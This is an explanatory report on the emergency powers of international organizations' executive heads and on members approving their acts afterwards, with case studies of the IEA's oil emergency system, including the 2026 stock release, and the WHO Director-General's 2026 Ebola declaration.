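# Emergency powers of the heads of international organizations, and approval of their acts afterwards

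## Who may act when the member states have not yet met

States create international organizations by treaty to do a shared job, such as tracking epidemics, inspecting nuclear sites or managing an oil shortage. The member states make the important decisions together, in meetings. When a crisis begins between meetings, the only person able to act for the organization may be its executive head, who has a title such as Director-General, Secretary-General or Executive Director. An emergency power is authority to act in a crisis without the approval normally required first. The law of international organizations gives fairly little guidance on how much of this power an executive head should have, or on what the members can do afterwards about an act they never approved. Member states have mostly worked out answers one crisis at a time.

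### Assembly, board and secretariat

Most international organizations have an assembly, a board and a secretariat. The assembly includes every member state, usually meets about once a year and sets general rules. The board includes only some of the member states at any time, and *Structure of IOs* (Annoni, 2018) describes it as the organ that meets and decides at shorter notice. Both are called governing bodies. The secretariat is the permanent international staff, who work under the executive head and continue working between meetings of the governing bodies.

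Klabbers (2023) argues in *Of Cheques and Balances* that the organs of an international organization should help each other, because states set up these organizations as common projects. Comparing the organs to a parliament, a cabinet and a civil service that check one another is therefore misleading. The board exists largely to do what the assembly cannot do because it does not sit all year, and the secretariat serves both. As a result, there are few checks, and courts that can review an organization's acts are rare.

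Where the founding treaty does not rank the organs, Klabbers finds two working principles. Each organ interprets its own powers, at least at first, and if two organs disagree, the more representative one prevails. No court has laid down the second principle; Klabbers infers it from the value of representation. Klabbers has mainly assemblies and boards in mind, but if the same principles hold for an executive head, she interprets her own powers first and the members can overrule her interpretation once they meet.

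### How long it takes to get them into the room

Much of the delay comes from rules that protect members. States need notice to send delegates, and delegates need to see the papers before they can ask their capitals for instructions. For example, an older edition of the *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Board of the World Health Organization* gives members eight weeks' notice of a regular session and the papers six weeks ahead. The board normally discusses an item only after members have had the papers for forty-eight hours, and it needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the World Health Assembly*, delegates to the full assembly also need credentials from a head of state, a minister or another appropriate authority.

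The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can move faster, but its *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, as amended to 1989, set the same two-thirds quorum and bar a vote on any proposal that costs money until the Director General has reported on the cost. Across organizations, the waiting time ranges from twelve hours' notice for one kind of session under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* to as much as ninety days for a special session of the IAEA General Conference, which includes all the agency's members.

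| Governing body | Ordinary route | Fastest route in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 60 days' notice | Emergency special session within 24 hours of a valid request, with 12 hours' notice |
| World Health Assembly | 60 days' notice | Special session within 90 days of a request, with at least 30 days' notice |
| WHO Executive Board | 8 weeks' notice | Special session on a date that the Director-General fixes after consulting the chair |
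| IAEA General Conference | One session a year | Special session as soon as possible, at most 90 days after the request |
| IAEA Board of Governors | 72 hours' notice | The chair can waive the 72 hours |

The UN Charter has no provision for the General Assembly's fast route, as Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) point out in *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers*. The Assembly created it in 1950 by a resolution, *Uniting for Peace*, for cases in which deadlock stops the Security Council from acting on a threat to peace. Some members objected that the Assembly was encroaching on the Council's powers. The twenty-four hours run only from a request by the Security Council, on the vote of any nine members, or by a majority of all UN members. If a single state asks, the others have up to thirty days to say whether they agree.

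Members may also take months to use a fast procedure for meeting. WHO's Director-General declared an emergency over Ebola in August 2014 and over COVID-19 in January 2020. WHO lists a special session of its board on Ebola on 25 January 2015 and another on COVID-19 on 5 and 6 October 2020. Members had regular meetings between the COVID-19 declaration and the special session, but neither the board nor the assembly held a regular session between the Ebola declaration and January 2015, so the board went more than five months without meeting on that emergency. Video links help somewhat, because delegates don't have to fly. The board held a hybrid special session in December 2023, with some members in the room and others online (WHO, 2023). But delegates still need instructions, and getting them can require a health ministry, a foreign ministry and a treasury to agree.

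### Where an executive head's authority comes from

An executive head who acts in the meantime needs some legal footing, and there are three places to look for it.

One source of authority is the treaty text. Lawyers call a power express when the wording grants it. The International Health Regulations, a binding instrument among WHO members, expressly let the Director-General determine that an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. Other texts are much more restrictive. The IAEA Director General works under the authority and control of the Board, and must urgently notify the Board of any fact that may require it to intervene. This duty leaves open what the Director General may do while the Board assembles.

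A governing body can also delegate one of its own powers to the executive head. It may do so through a standing rule, a budget line or a resolution for one crisis, and it can later limit or revoke the delegation. The WHO constitution, for instance, allows the board to authorize the Director-General to take the steps needed to fight an epidemic. The weakness of delegation is that the members must either have foreseen the problem at an earlier meeting or meet now.

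If neither is available, the executive head can claim an implied power, meaning one that the organization needs to do its job although no text mentions it. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal note that such powers let organizations react without waiting for slow assemblies, and that they invite dispute for the same reason. Members may disagree about whether a power is implied or its use is ultra vires, meaning outside the legal powers of the organization or of the officer who acted. International judges have accepted implied powers in principle, but how far those powers extend is still contested.

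In 1962 the UN Secretary-General sent military observers to West New Guinea without prior authorization from the General Assembly or the Security Council. According to the United Nations' *Historical background* on the mission, no Secretary-General had done this before. Indonesia and the Netherlands had agreed to stop fighting over the territory, and their memorandum gave UN personnel tasks such as observing the ceasefire. United Nations records list the Secretary-General's military adviser and 21 observers, deployed from 18 August to 21 September. On 21 September the General Assembly authorized the Secretary-General to carry out the tasks in the agreement. This was an unusually easy case, since both governments with troops on the ground had wanted the observers there.

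Almost every state has emergency provisions somewhere in its legal order, but Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, finds that international organizations generally lack them. Their heads also have no police or army to enforce a decision, so it works only as long as the members go along with it. Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that an organization is unlikely to take on emergency powers without at least the tacit consent of its most powerful members. If so, the support of a powerful member may help a head more than a good legal argument.

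### Four things that people call approval

After a crisis, people often say that the members "accepted" what the executive head did. This can mean four different things, which an invented case helps to distinguish. Suppose twelve states jointly own a canal. On a Saturday afternoon an inspector finds a crack in a lock gate, and the executive head closes the canal. The board cannot meet before Wednesday. Forty ships are waiting, some of them loaded with fruit, and most belong to companies from three of the twelve members.

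If the board adopted a rule last year allowing the head to shut a lock for up to seven days when an inspector reports a crack, she had approval in advance, and her order was valid as soon as she gave it. The members can still reopen the canal on Wednesday or rewrite the rule, but a shipowner cannot argue that she had no authority on Saturday. However, the rule covers only what its drafters thought of. If it applies to cracks in the gates and the crack is in the lock wall, she does not have advance approval.

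Without the rule, she closes the canal on her own judgement, and the board votes on Wednesday to approve the closure. This is ex post ratification, a decision by the governing body, after the act, that approves it and gives it lasting effect. Between Saturday and Wednesday, nobody could be certain that the closure was valid. The vote removes that doubt, provided the board makes clear whether its approval applies from Saturday or only from Wednesday. The board can also approve the closure only until Friday, or refuse approval altogether. A refusal reopens the lock but does not undo any harm to the fruit during the closure.

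Organizations also follow this sequence in ordinary business, but a board acts first instead of an officer. In July 2013 the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2013), which regulates mining on the international seabed, amended its exploration rules and applied them at once, "pending their approval by the Assembly", where all members are represented.

In the canal case, the board may also meet on Wednesday without discussing the closure. The agenda is full, the three unhappy members can see that they would lose a vote, and nobody raises the matter, so the lock stays shut. This silent acceptance is hard to interpret, because some members may approve, some may not care, and some may object but lack the votes. Unless a rule gives silence a fixed legal effect, the board has decided nothing. Even so, the next executive head who wants to order a closure will probably cite the episode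 as a precedent.

Finally, the board may appoint a panel. The following spring, months after the canal has reopened, the panel reports that the crack was harmless and that a second engineer could have established this by Saturday evening. The executive head may lose her job over the finding, and the board may write the rule it lacked, but the finding cannot undo the closure. International organizations depend heavily on reviews like this, which can only criticize, because the legal alternatives are so limited. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal explain that only states can be parties to a contested case before the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The Court can give an advisory opinion about an organization's powers but cannot enforce it. National courts have generally turned claimants away because the organizations enjoy immunity.

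### Acting too late and acting wrongly

Suppose closing the canal costs the shipping companies $2 million a day, or $8 million from Saturday to Wednesday, and a failed gate would do $400 million of damage. Closing is then cheaper if the chance of failure before Wednesday is above 2%, so an executive head who waits for certainty will wait too long. But if the head closes the canal at a 2% risk, the gate would have held anyway in about 49 cases out of 50, and each time three members will have paid for a closure that turned out to be unnecessary.

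The calculation favours closing the lock partly because the act is protective and reversible. It is protective because it reduces a danger without giving the executive head or any member a new advantage. It is reversible because, except for the fruit, the members can undo its effects with acceptable losses if they reject it. If she had instead handed control of the locks to one member's navy, the same 2% would have been a very weak justification.

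The arithmetic also holds only if the officer is honest and competent. Klabbers retells, with some caution, a story from a journalist's book about Edouard Saouma, who headed the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization during the Ethiopian famine of 1984. Saouma is said to have held back food aid for nearly three weeks because he disliked an Ethiopian delegate, and to have released it once Ethiopia recalled the man. Whether or not the story is true, it describes abuse by inaction, which a rule against overstepping one's mandate would not cover. According to Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, lawyers broadly agree that organizations should answer for misusing emergency powers, but the idea that they should answer for failing to use them is much less developed.

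People have long disagreed about whether members can write good rules for emergencies in advance. The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in the 1920s that no legal norm can handle a real emergency, and that a constitution can at most name the person who decides. Astrid Séville disagrees in *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, a forum by Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021). Séville cites Germany's handling of COVID-19, where the restrictions were based on an existing infection law and courts sometimes ruled against them. That seems a good answer to Schmitt for states. It applies only partly to international organizations, because Germany relied heavily on strong courts and most organizations have none. Their members can adopt similar written rules, but must largely strike down bad decisions themselves when they meet.

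Anyone who designs such a power, or judges one that an executive head has already used, has to answer roughly these questions:

1. What condition must hold before anyone may use the power (the trigger), and can the members fix it as a number, as the International Energy Agency did for oil shortages?
2. If no number will do, who judges? At the WHO the Director-General decides, after hearing experts.
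3. Which acts are open to an executive head who has no written emergency power, like the head of the IAEA during the Fukushima accident and the war around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant?
4. How much money may the head spend without asking?
5. What if the act is one that nobody can take back, such as the European Central Bank's public promise in 2012 to defend the euro?
6. If the members never vote, does the act end on a set date (automatic lapse) or stand until they end it (automatic continuation)?
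7. By what test does a court or a member decide afterwards whether the act was lawful?
8. Who investigates once the crisis is over, and with what access to the records?
9. What stops a power taken for one crisis from becoming permanent?
10. Which of these answers would suit a joint AI lab, meaning a laboratory for frontier AI that several states own and govern together? None exists yet, so its founders could still settle what the director may do alone, and how the members review it, before the first emergency.

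## Setting the trigger in advance: the International Energy Agency's oil emergency system

The founders of the International Energy Agency (IEA) thought they could define the trigger for emergency measures as a number. Sixteen oil-importing states joined the agency in November 1974, a year after the start of an Arab oil embargo during which prices more than tripled. In that crisis, the industrial countries could have responded jointly only through the OECD, their economic organization, and only if every member agreed. The IEA's official history of its first twenty years traces the agency's emergency rules to this experience. The founders wanted officials to start emergency measures by a technical decision that governments could overrule afterwards.

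The treaty they signed, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, therefore gives the agency's head, the Executive Director, an unusual kind of emergency power. The secretariat, which the director leads, determines whether supplies have fallen by a stated percentage. Once it reports that they have, emergency measures follow unless a large majority of members votes to stop them. The director cannot order anyone to release or share oil.

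### Seven per cent and twelve per cent

The treaty compares any loss of oil with consumption in a base period, which is the most recent four quarters, with a one-quarter delay to collect the data. If the members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, supplies equal to at least 7% of their daily consumption, each must cut its own consumption by 7%, and they share the available oil by a formula. If the loss reaches 12%, the compulsory cut rises to 10%. If a loss of supply would reduce a single member's consumption by more than 7%, that member bears the first 7% and the others make up the rest.

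Members must also keep emergency reserves, now equal to 90 days of net oil imports. A member with more than the required amount can use the surplus instead of cutting consumption.

Suppose a group of members normally uses 40 million barrels a day, and a war cuts its supply by 4 million, to 36 million. The loss is 10%, so every member cuts consumption by 7%, and the group's permitted consumption falls to 37.2 million. That is still 1.2 million barrels a day more than the supply, and the difference has to come from emergency reserves. Members cover it in proportion to the reserves the treaty requires each of them to hold.

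One member of this group normally uses 2 million barrels a day, produces no oil and must hold 5% of the reserves. In the emergency it may consume 1.86 million barrels a day. It must draw 60,000 of those from its reserves (5% of 1.2 million), so it has a right to 1.8 million from production and imports. If it is receiving only 1.5 million, the others owe it 300,000 barrels a day, which it buys at roughly the market price. A member that has a right to 3.66 million but still receives 3.9 million must give up 240,000.

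If the war had cut supply by 2.7 million barrels a day, the loss would have been 6.75%, and no member country would have had any obligation to the others.

### Twenty-three days, and who can stop the clock

| Step under Article 19 | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| The secretariat reports its finding | At once | 0 |
| The Management Committee meets to check the data | 48 hours | 2 |
| The committee reports to the Governing Board | 48 hours | 4 |
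| The Governing Board meets | 48 hours | 6 |
| The Board's chance to stop the measures runs out | 48 hours | 8 |
| Members carry out the measures | 15 days | 23 |

The Management Committee consists of senior officials from the member governments. It reviews the accuracy of the data and passes on its members' views, but under the treaty it has no vote on whether to activate the measures. The Governing Board, made up of ministers or their delegates, can stop the measures, activate only some of them or change the deadline. If it does none of these in the last 48 hours it is allowed, activation counts as confirmed. The official history gives the maximum as 24 days, but the limits in the treaty add up to 23. The Board can also act faster, and if it is unanimous it can start emergency measures on the first day.

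The Board can stop the measures only by a special majority, defined in Article 62. The article's voting table lists thirty states and does not include Norway and Latvia, which are also IEA members. Each listed state has 3 general votes, 90 in all, and the thirty share another 100 votes according to their oil consumption. The United States has 42 of these, Japan has 14 and Estonia has none. Stopping measures for the whole group takes 60% of the combined 190 votes, which is 114, and also 68 of the 90 general votes, so at least 23 states must vote to stop.

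Any eight states can therefore keep the measures in force by not voting to stop them. Sometimes four are enough. The United States, Japan, Germany and Spain hold 77 combined votes, which leaves the other members with 113, one too few to stop the measures. The United States cannot block a vote to stop them alone. The twenty European Union members in the table cannot stop the measures by themselves, because they have only 60 general votes. If the finding concerns a single country, the requirement rises to 81 general votes, or 27 states. An ordinary majority can reverse a decision to stop the measures at any time.

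The drafters also planned for the secretariat failing to act. Any member can ask it for a finding and, if none comes within 72 hours, can take the matter to the committee and then to the Board. But the Board then needs a majority in favour to act, so the reversed vote applies only after the secretariat has made a finding.

Ending the measures works in a similar way. When the secretariat finds that the loss has dropped below the threshold, the measures end unless a special majority keeps them. Without such a finding, ending them early takes a special majority. However, once half of the required reserves have been called on, tougher measures need a vote in favour from the Board.

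### How much judgement the percentage hides

The secretariat has to estimate a good deal to work out whether supplies have fallen by 7%, although it seems that anyone with the right data could do the calculation. Under the method in use in 1994, according to the official history, past consumption came from routine statistics. For the oil still available, the secretariat used detailed reports from companies and governments if it had them. If not, it started from an earlier forecast, estimated how much oil the world had lost and assumed that the members had lost a proportionate share.

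The Executive Director also has some freedom over which losses count. In June 1980 Ulf Lantzke, then Executive Director, wrote to the members that the system was meant for events such as embargoes, wars and major natural disasters, not for strikes, normal market movements or brief shortages. The Board later added this interpretation to the agency's emergency manual. A director who expects a 7% shortage to end in a few weeks therefore has grounds for not making a finding.

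The data can also be poor. In *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, warned that inaccurate figures could delay the system and distort what each country owed. The largest discrepancies were in the oil trade figures of the United States, Norway, the United Kingdom and Canada. The IEA said that during a test in 1983, the countries with the largest discrepancies had not tried hard enough to resolve them. In the invented group above, the threshold is 2.8 million barrels a day, so an error of 100,000 barrels could determine whether 40 million barrels a day came under international rules.

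Members also control access to some of the evidence. On 9 August 1990, a week after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Executive Director called for detailed emergency data from oil companies. American companies needed antitrust protection before they could supply it, and the US government gave its approval on 17 August, eight days after the call. The treaty allows at most eight days for the entire process from finding to confirmation.

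### Why the members built a second system

The agency's first real crisis began when Iranian oil exports almost stopped in December 1978. By March 1979 the secretariat judged the group's loss serious but below 7%, although some members may have lost more. The Board agreed to reduce demand by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5% of consumption. It said the commitment was political and not legally binding, and it set no targets for individual countries.

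GAO found that the members never met this target. They were also free to keep buying, and they increased their stocks by 387 million barrels, or 14%, while prices climbed. Prices doubled during 1979 and rose again after Iraq and Iran went to war in 1980, when oil for immediate delivery reached about $40 a barrel. The group's loss of oil supply did not come near 7% in either year.

In May 1979 Sweden, which had a shortage above the single-country threshold, asked the Board to activate the system. It was the only such request in the agency's first twenty years. The Board found too little support for activation and asked the secretariat to investigate further. The secretariat attributed the shortage to a hard winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, price controls and technical problems. Several oil companies offered to consider helping, and the shortage eased. Because the secretariat had not made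 a finding in Sweden's favour, Sweden had needed the votes of other members, who preferred to look for another solution.

In December 1981 the Board adopted a looser procedure for disruptions of any size. The Executive Director would start consultations, and the Board would have to meet promptly and decide what to do, if anything. A further decision in July 1984 set out how members would coordinate releases from their emergency stocks. According to the official history, the drawback is that these releases need a political decision first, which the treaty had tried to avoid.

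Members had good reasons to accept that drawback. Releasing stocks puts oil on the market quickly, and each government draws on its own reserves. The treaty measures would require a government to restrict consumption at home and perhaps send oil abroad at the same time. In February 1995 the Board went further and agreed, without changing the treaty text, that even in a supply shortfall above 7% it would normally consider stock releases and other measures before oil sharing.

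### The plan of January 1991

The IEA's members had several months to prepare during the Gulf crisis. The embargo on Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil took 4.3 million barrels a day off the market, but other producers made up much of the loss, and the members' shortfall never reached the 7% threshold. The Board met repeatedly during the autumn of 1990, and by December every member had taken the national decisions needed to act at once.

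The UN Security Council had given Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. On 11 January, the Board adopted a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available if war broke out, about four-fifths of it from stocks and most of the rest from lower consumption. This time, almost every country had its own figure, from 1.125 million barrels a day for the United States to 2,000 for Luxembourg. The plan would start when the Executive Director, Helga Steeg, gave notice after consulting the governments. She did so on 17 January, the day the air campaign began, after long telephone consultations.

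The Board had agreed to meet within ten days of the notice. It met on 28 January, a day late, and decided to keep the plan in force. It ended the plan on 6 March, less than a week after the fighting stopped. Steeg had approval in advance, so the January meeting was a review rather than a ratification.

The plan's effect on the oil market is hard to judge. Buyers took only about half of the oil that the US and German authorities offered. The agency's group of government experts thought that the early allied military advantage had a decisive effect on markets, and also credited the plan with calming them. The director could act within hours of the outbreak of war because the members had already argued over the amounts.

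The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* counts the 1991 plan as the first of six collective actions. The others followed hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the Libyan civil war in 2011, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (twice) and the Iran war in 2026. An IEA brochure from 2012 puts the peak loss of supply at 1.5 million barrels a day in 2005 and 1.6 million in 2011, or only about 2% of world consumption. The members could act on both losses under the looser procedure.

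### What happened in 2026

War with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, nearly stopped. The members held an extraordinary meeting on 10 March. By late the next morning, oil had touched almost $120 a barrel and the agency had proposed releasing 400 million barrels, as Bloomberg reported in *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026). Japan had already said it would release some of its own stocks whatever the others decided. Less than five hours later, Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026) reported that the members had agreed.

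All 32 members voted for the release. It was more than twice the previous record of 182.7 million barrels, set during the 2022 energy shock (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The United States promised 172 million barrels (BOE Report, 2026), or 43% of the total, which is very close to its share of the treaty's consumption votes (42 of 100). The IEA (2026) announced on 15 March that members in Asia and Oceania would make oil available immediately and those in Europe and the Americas from the end of March.

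The members decided unanimously to release stocks. They did not use the treaty procedure, under which a secretariat finding takes effect unless members object. The agency's description of its current practice is similar. The secretariat assesses the disruption, governments consult for a couple of days and the members agree on a response. The description includes no percentage.

Yet the loss was probably large enough for the treaty to apply. The world used about 101 million barrels a day before the war, according to 2 News' *Oil Prices*. KeyFacts Energy's *A Deepening Crisis in Oil Markets and Beyond* (2026), citing the IEA's monthly market report, put the amount shut in by May at more than 14 million barrels a day. That is about 14% of world consumption. If the members lost oil in the same proportion, as the 1994 method assumes when better data are missing, their loss was well over 7% and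 possibly over 12%.

This estimate is rough, because extra production elsewhere would lower the figure and members such as the United States and Canada produce a lot of their own oil. But other producers would have had to add almost 7 million barrels a day to bring the worldwide loss below 7%. A formal finding would have needed figures for the members' own supplies, and the agency announced none.

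By August, more than 100 million of the promised 400 million barrels of oil had still not reached the market. Most of what remained was crude oil, while the tightest markets were for refined products (as Oil & Gas Journal noted). Diesel prices reached record highs in many countries. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) describes what followed. President Trump warned that he might ban US diesel exports unless other members of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, put more fuel on the market. The G7 agreed on Friday 2 October to release 100 million barrels, and the following Wednesday the IEA agreed to speed up its release and give priority to diesel. Some governments and analysts pointed out that members had already promised much of this oil in March.

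On 15 October the Governing Board confirmed that members had released about 330 million barrels and that the total would exceed 400 million because some were giving more than they had pledged, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The 330 million barrels averaged about 1.5 million a day over the 218 days since the decision, roughly a tenth of the production shut in during May. Fatih Birol, the Executive Director, had said in April that stock releases were "not a solution" to a loss of this size. Members could have released more. Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026) reported that they still had about 1.1 billion barrels of public emergency stocks in early October.

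### When a number is worth having

The case for a numerical trigger is that it makes political delay harder. A government cannot avoid a decision by staying away from the meeting, and objectors have to find 22 allies within eight days. The trigger also prevents the executive head from declaring an emergency over a 3% loss just because a powerful member is worried about petrol prices.

In March 2026 the members hardly needed this protection. They reached a unanimous decision eleven days after the war began, partly because nearly all of them were worried about the same prices, and partly because Japan, like any other member, could release its own oil without waiting for an objector. Delay is more dangerous when members have to act on something they hold in common, because one refusal can then stop them all.

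The number would have been more useful later in the year. The March decision left much of the timing to national plans, and releases slowed over the summer until a threat from the US president and a G7 deal sped them up. A rule that required the Board to vote again whenever the loss stayed above a set level might have sped up releases sooner, with less dependence on one member's threats.

The 7% threshold, though, has been a poor test of when an oil shortage does harm. The 1979 shortage did great damage without reaching it. The loss in 2026 was probably above it, but a count of all barrels together would not have shown that diesel was the worst problem. Any single number is likely to have this weakness, because drafters choose it with the last crisis in mind. In 1974 they were thinking of an embargo that removed crude oil from the market.

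Whether the threshold is met also depends on who measures the loss. The treaty gives this job to the secretariat because its staff are supposed to be neutral. But the Governing Board appoints the Executive Director, members and their companies supply the data, and the letter of 1980 gives the director respectable reasons to wait. The reversed vote makes it harder for members to block a finding, but it has no effect if the secretariat never makes one. The agency has not activated the sharing system in more than fifty years, perhaps because stock releases worked better, or perhaps because no director wanted to impose rationing and oil sharing on governments that plainly preferred something else.

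The 1991 plan looks like a better model for a danger that members can see coming. Members agreed on the amounts while they had time to negotiate, the executive head decided when to activate the plan, and the Board reviewed her decision eleven days later. But the members had five months to prepare and a public deadline for the war. For a crisis without such warning, a threshold that requires members to meet seems more useful than one that also fixes their response in advance.

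## Leaving the judgement to one person: the WHO Director-General's declaration of a health emergency

A fixed number of cases or deaths would not work as a trigger for epidemics in the way the IEA's founders hoped a 7% shortfall would work for oil. When the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak on 17 May 2026, laboratories had confirmed ten cases in two countries. By 24 November the epidemic had passed 12,000 cases, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). A threshold of ten cases would have caught this epidemic early, but many outbreaks reach ten cases and then die out.

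The states that wrote the International Health Regulations therefore left the judgement to the Director-General. WHO's members adopted the present version in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak, and amended it in 2024. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for 182 of the 196 states then taking part, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*.

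### The definition and the 48 hours

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Nearly all of these terms need interpretation. In WHO's statement of 17 May, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus gave reasons for each part of the definition. The virus had already reached Uganda in two travellers with no apparent link to each other. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus. Eight of the first 13 samples from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were positive, which suggested an outbreak much larger than the one on record. Tedros thus treated poor information as a reason to act, whereas a rule based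 on confirmed case counts would have meant waiting for more data.

Under Article 12, a Director-General who thinks an emergency is occurring must consult the states where it is occurring. If they agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a panel of experts, which recommendations to issue. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General must consult the committee on whether there is an emergency before deciding. An affected government can therefore delay the decision somewhat but cannot veto it. It may put its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement to do so.

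Articles 48 and 49 give the Director-General a great deal of control over the committee. He chooses its members, mostly from a roster of experts he also appoints, although every state may choose one person for the roster. At least one committee member should be an expert nominated by an affected state. The Director-General calls the meeting, sets the agenda and supplies the information and the draft recommendations. The committee then gives its views, and Article 49 leaves the final determination to the Director-General.

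The 2024 amendments, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) marks up clause by clause, added a higher level called a pandemic emergency. It applies only to a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely among states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
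- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it needs rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The new level adds little to the Director-General's powers. It appears in the amended text mostly in the phrase "including a pandemic emergency", so both levels have the same consequences. The members rejected a proposal for a lower level, an "early action alert" for events that do not yet amount to an emergency. A Director-General who is worried but unsure must still either declare an emergency or not.

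### What changes when he declares one

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as non-binding advice. The declaration also allows WHO to circulate a government's reports about an outbreak generally among other states, which it normally may not do until it has confirmed international spread or one of a few other conditions holds. The Director-General must also then work to remove barriers to medicines, vaccines and other health products.

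The declaration's practical effect depends mostly on what governments do next. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), by the legal researcher Reza Khabook, cites research on COVID-19 which found that governments routinely invoked the WHO declaration in executive decrees, and that courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful and proportionate. WHO can also encourage governments to act through its recommendations. In WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the Director-General recommended that the DRC and Uganda declare a national or local health emergency under their own laws, as appropriate, and prevent patients' contacts from travelling abroad. Travellers have no duties under WHO's advice, but they must obey any national order that follows from it.

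Funding also follows a declaration, though it is harder to say how much of it the declaration causes. Three days after declaring the emergency, Tedros announced another $3.4 million from WHO's contingency fund. Khabook reports that the European Union gave €15 million in humanitarian funding and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies. An outbreak on this scale would probably have attracted some of that aid anyway. Responders in the field still reported persistent shortfalls.

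Governments also react in ways that WHO advises against. In the statement of 17 May, WHO told other countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. Within days the United States banned entry to travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for ninety days and linked the measure to the football World Cup. The Regulations let states go beyond WHO's recommendations if they have scientific grounds and choose measures no more restrictive than necessary. Khabook doubts that blanket bans meet this test and warns that they discourage governments from reporting their next outbreak.

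A declaration can therefore do harm as well as warn. Much of the harm comes from other governments' reactions, and it falls on the countries that already have the disease. Ending the emergency later does not restore their lost trade. The duty to consult these countries first is therefore important, and it makes sense that only they can force a pause.

### Four declarations by the same Director-General

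Tedros has led WHO since 2017 and made all four declarations. In his early years he waited for the experts to recommend a declaration before making one. According to Eccleston-Turner's *Ebola epidemic officially declared a global health emergency*, the committee on an earlier Ebola epidemic in the DRC advised against a declaration at three meetings. It changed its advice on 17 July 2019, and Tedros declared the emergency that day. By then the epidemic had caused about 2,500 cases and 1,700 deaths.

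The committee met on 22 January 2020 to consider the new coronavirus, could not reach a conclusion, and held a vote, which was tied. This was the first tie on record, according to Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020). The Regulations did not prevent Tedros from declaring an emergency at that point, because the committee only advises him. He instead called the committee back, and declared the emergency on 30 January, after it had agreed.

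The committee on mpox, a viral disease then spreading in about 75 countries, met for the second time on 21 July 2022. Nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Two days later Tedros declared one anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. The legal position was fairly simple, because he had asked for the experts' advice, considered it and made the final determination himself, as Article 49 allows.

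In May 2026 Tedros went further and declared an emergency before convening a committee. The Congolese authorities announced the outbreak on 15 May, and he declared the emergency early on 17 May after consulting the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he said that no Director-General had ever done this before convening a committee, and that he did so because urgent action was needed. The committee met on 19 May. It agreed that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency, and rated the global risk as low, as Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* reported.

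Tedros waited for the committee's agreement in January 2020, but in May 2026 he acted before it met. The relevant wording of Article 12 hardly changed between those dates. The original text, WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005), already had the same sequence of consultation, agreement and request for recommendations. If the act of May 2026 was lawful, it would also have been lawful in January 2020, provided that China had agreed.

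### Whether Article 12 allowed it

WHO based the declaration on the second paragraph of Article 12, which covers cases where the Director-General and the affected states agree. It requires him to seek the committee's views "on appropriate temporary recommendations", but not on whether there is an emergency. Under the third paragraph, which covers disagreement, the determination itself has to follow the committee procedure. If the Director-General had to hear the committee before every determination, the third paragraph would add nothing. This contrast is the best argument for the declaration. Khabook, who also treats the declaration as well grounded in procedure, reads the two paragraphs in much the same way.

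A legal challenge to the declaration would start from the fourth paragraph, which lists five things that the Director-General "shall consider" in determining whether there is an emergency. One is the advice of the Emergency Committee, and there was no such advice on 17 May. WHO's statement of that day lists three of the five among the things Tedros had considered: information from the two governments, scientific evidence and an assessment of the risks. It doesn't mention the committee's advice or a standard questionnaire for judging outbreaks, but the list may be incomplete, because WHO introduced it with "inter alia".

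Other wording supports the objection. The second paragraph calls the view that the Director-General presents to the affected states a "preliminary determination", which suggests that a final one comes later. Article 48 lists whether an emergency exists as the first question on which the committee gives its views. On this reading, Tedros could tell the DRC and Uganda on Sunday what he thought, but should have waited until Tuesday to declare an emergency. Past practice also gives the objection some weight, because in all eight earlier emergencies the Director-General heard from a committee before making the declaration.

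One answer to the objection is that the committee gives its views only at the Director-General's request, so the duty to consider its advice can reasonably be read as covering only advice it has given. A Director-General's choice to ask early does not show that he has to. The objection would also leave the third paragraph with very little effect. The declaration therefore looks lawful on the better reading, but the text is unclear enough that a court, if one had jurisdiction, could decide otherwise.

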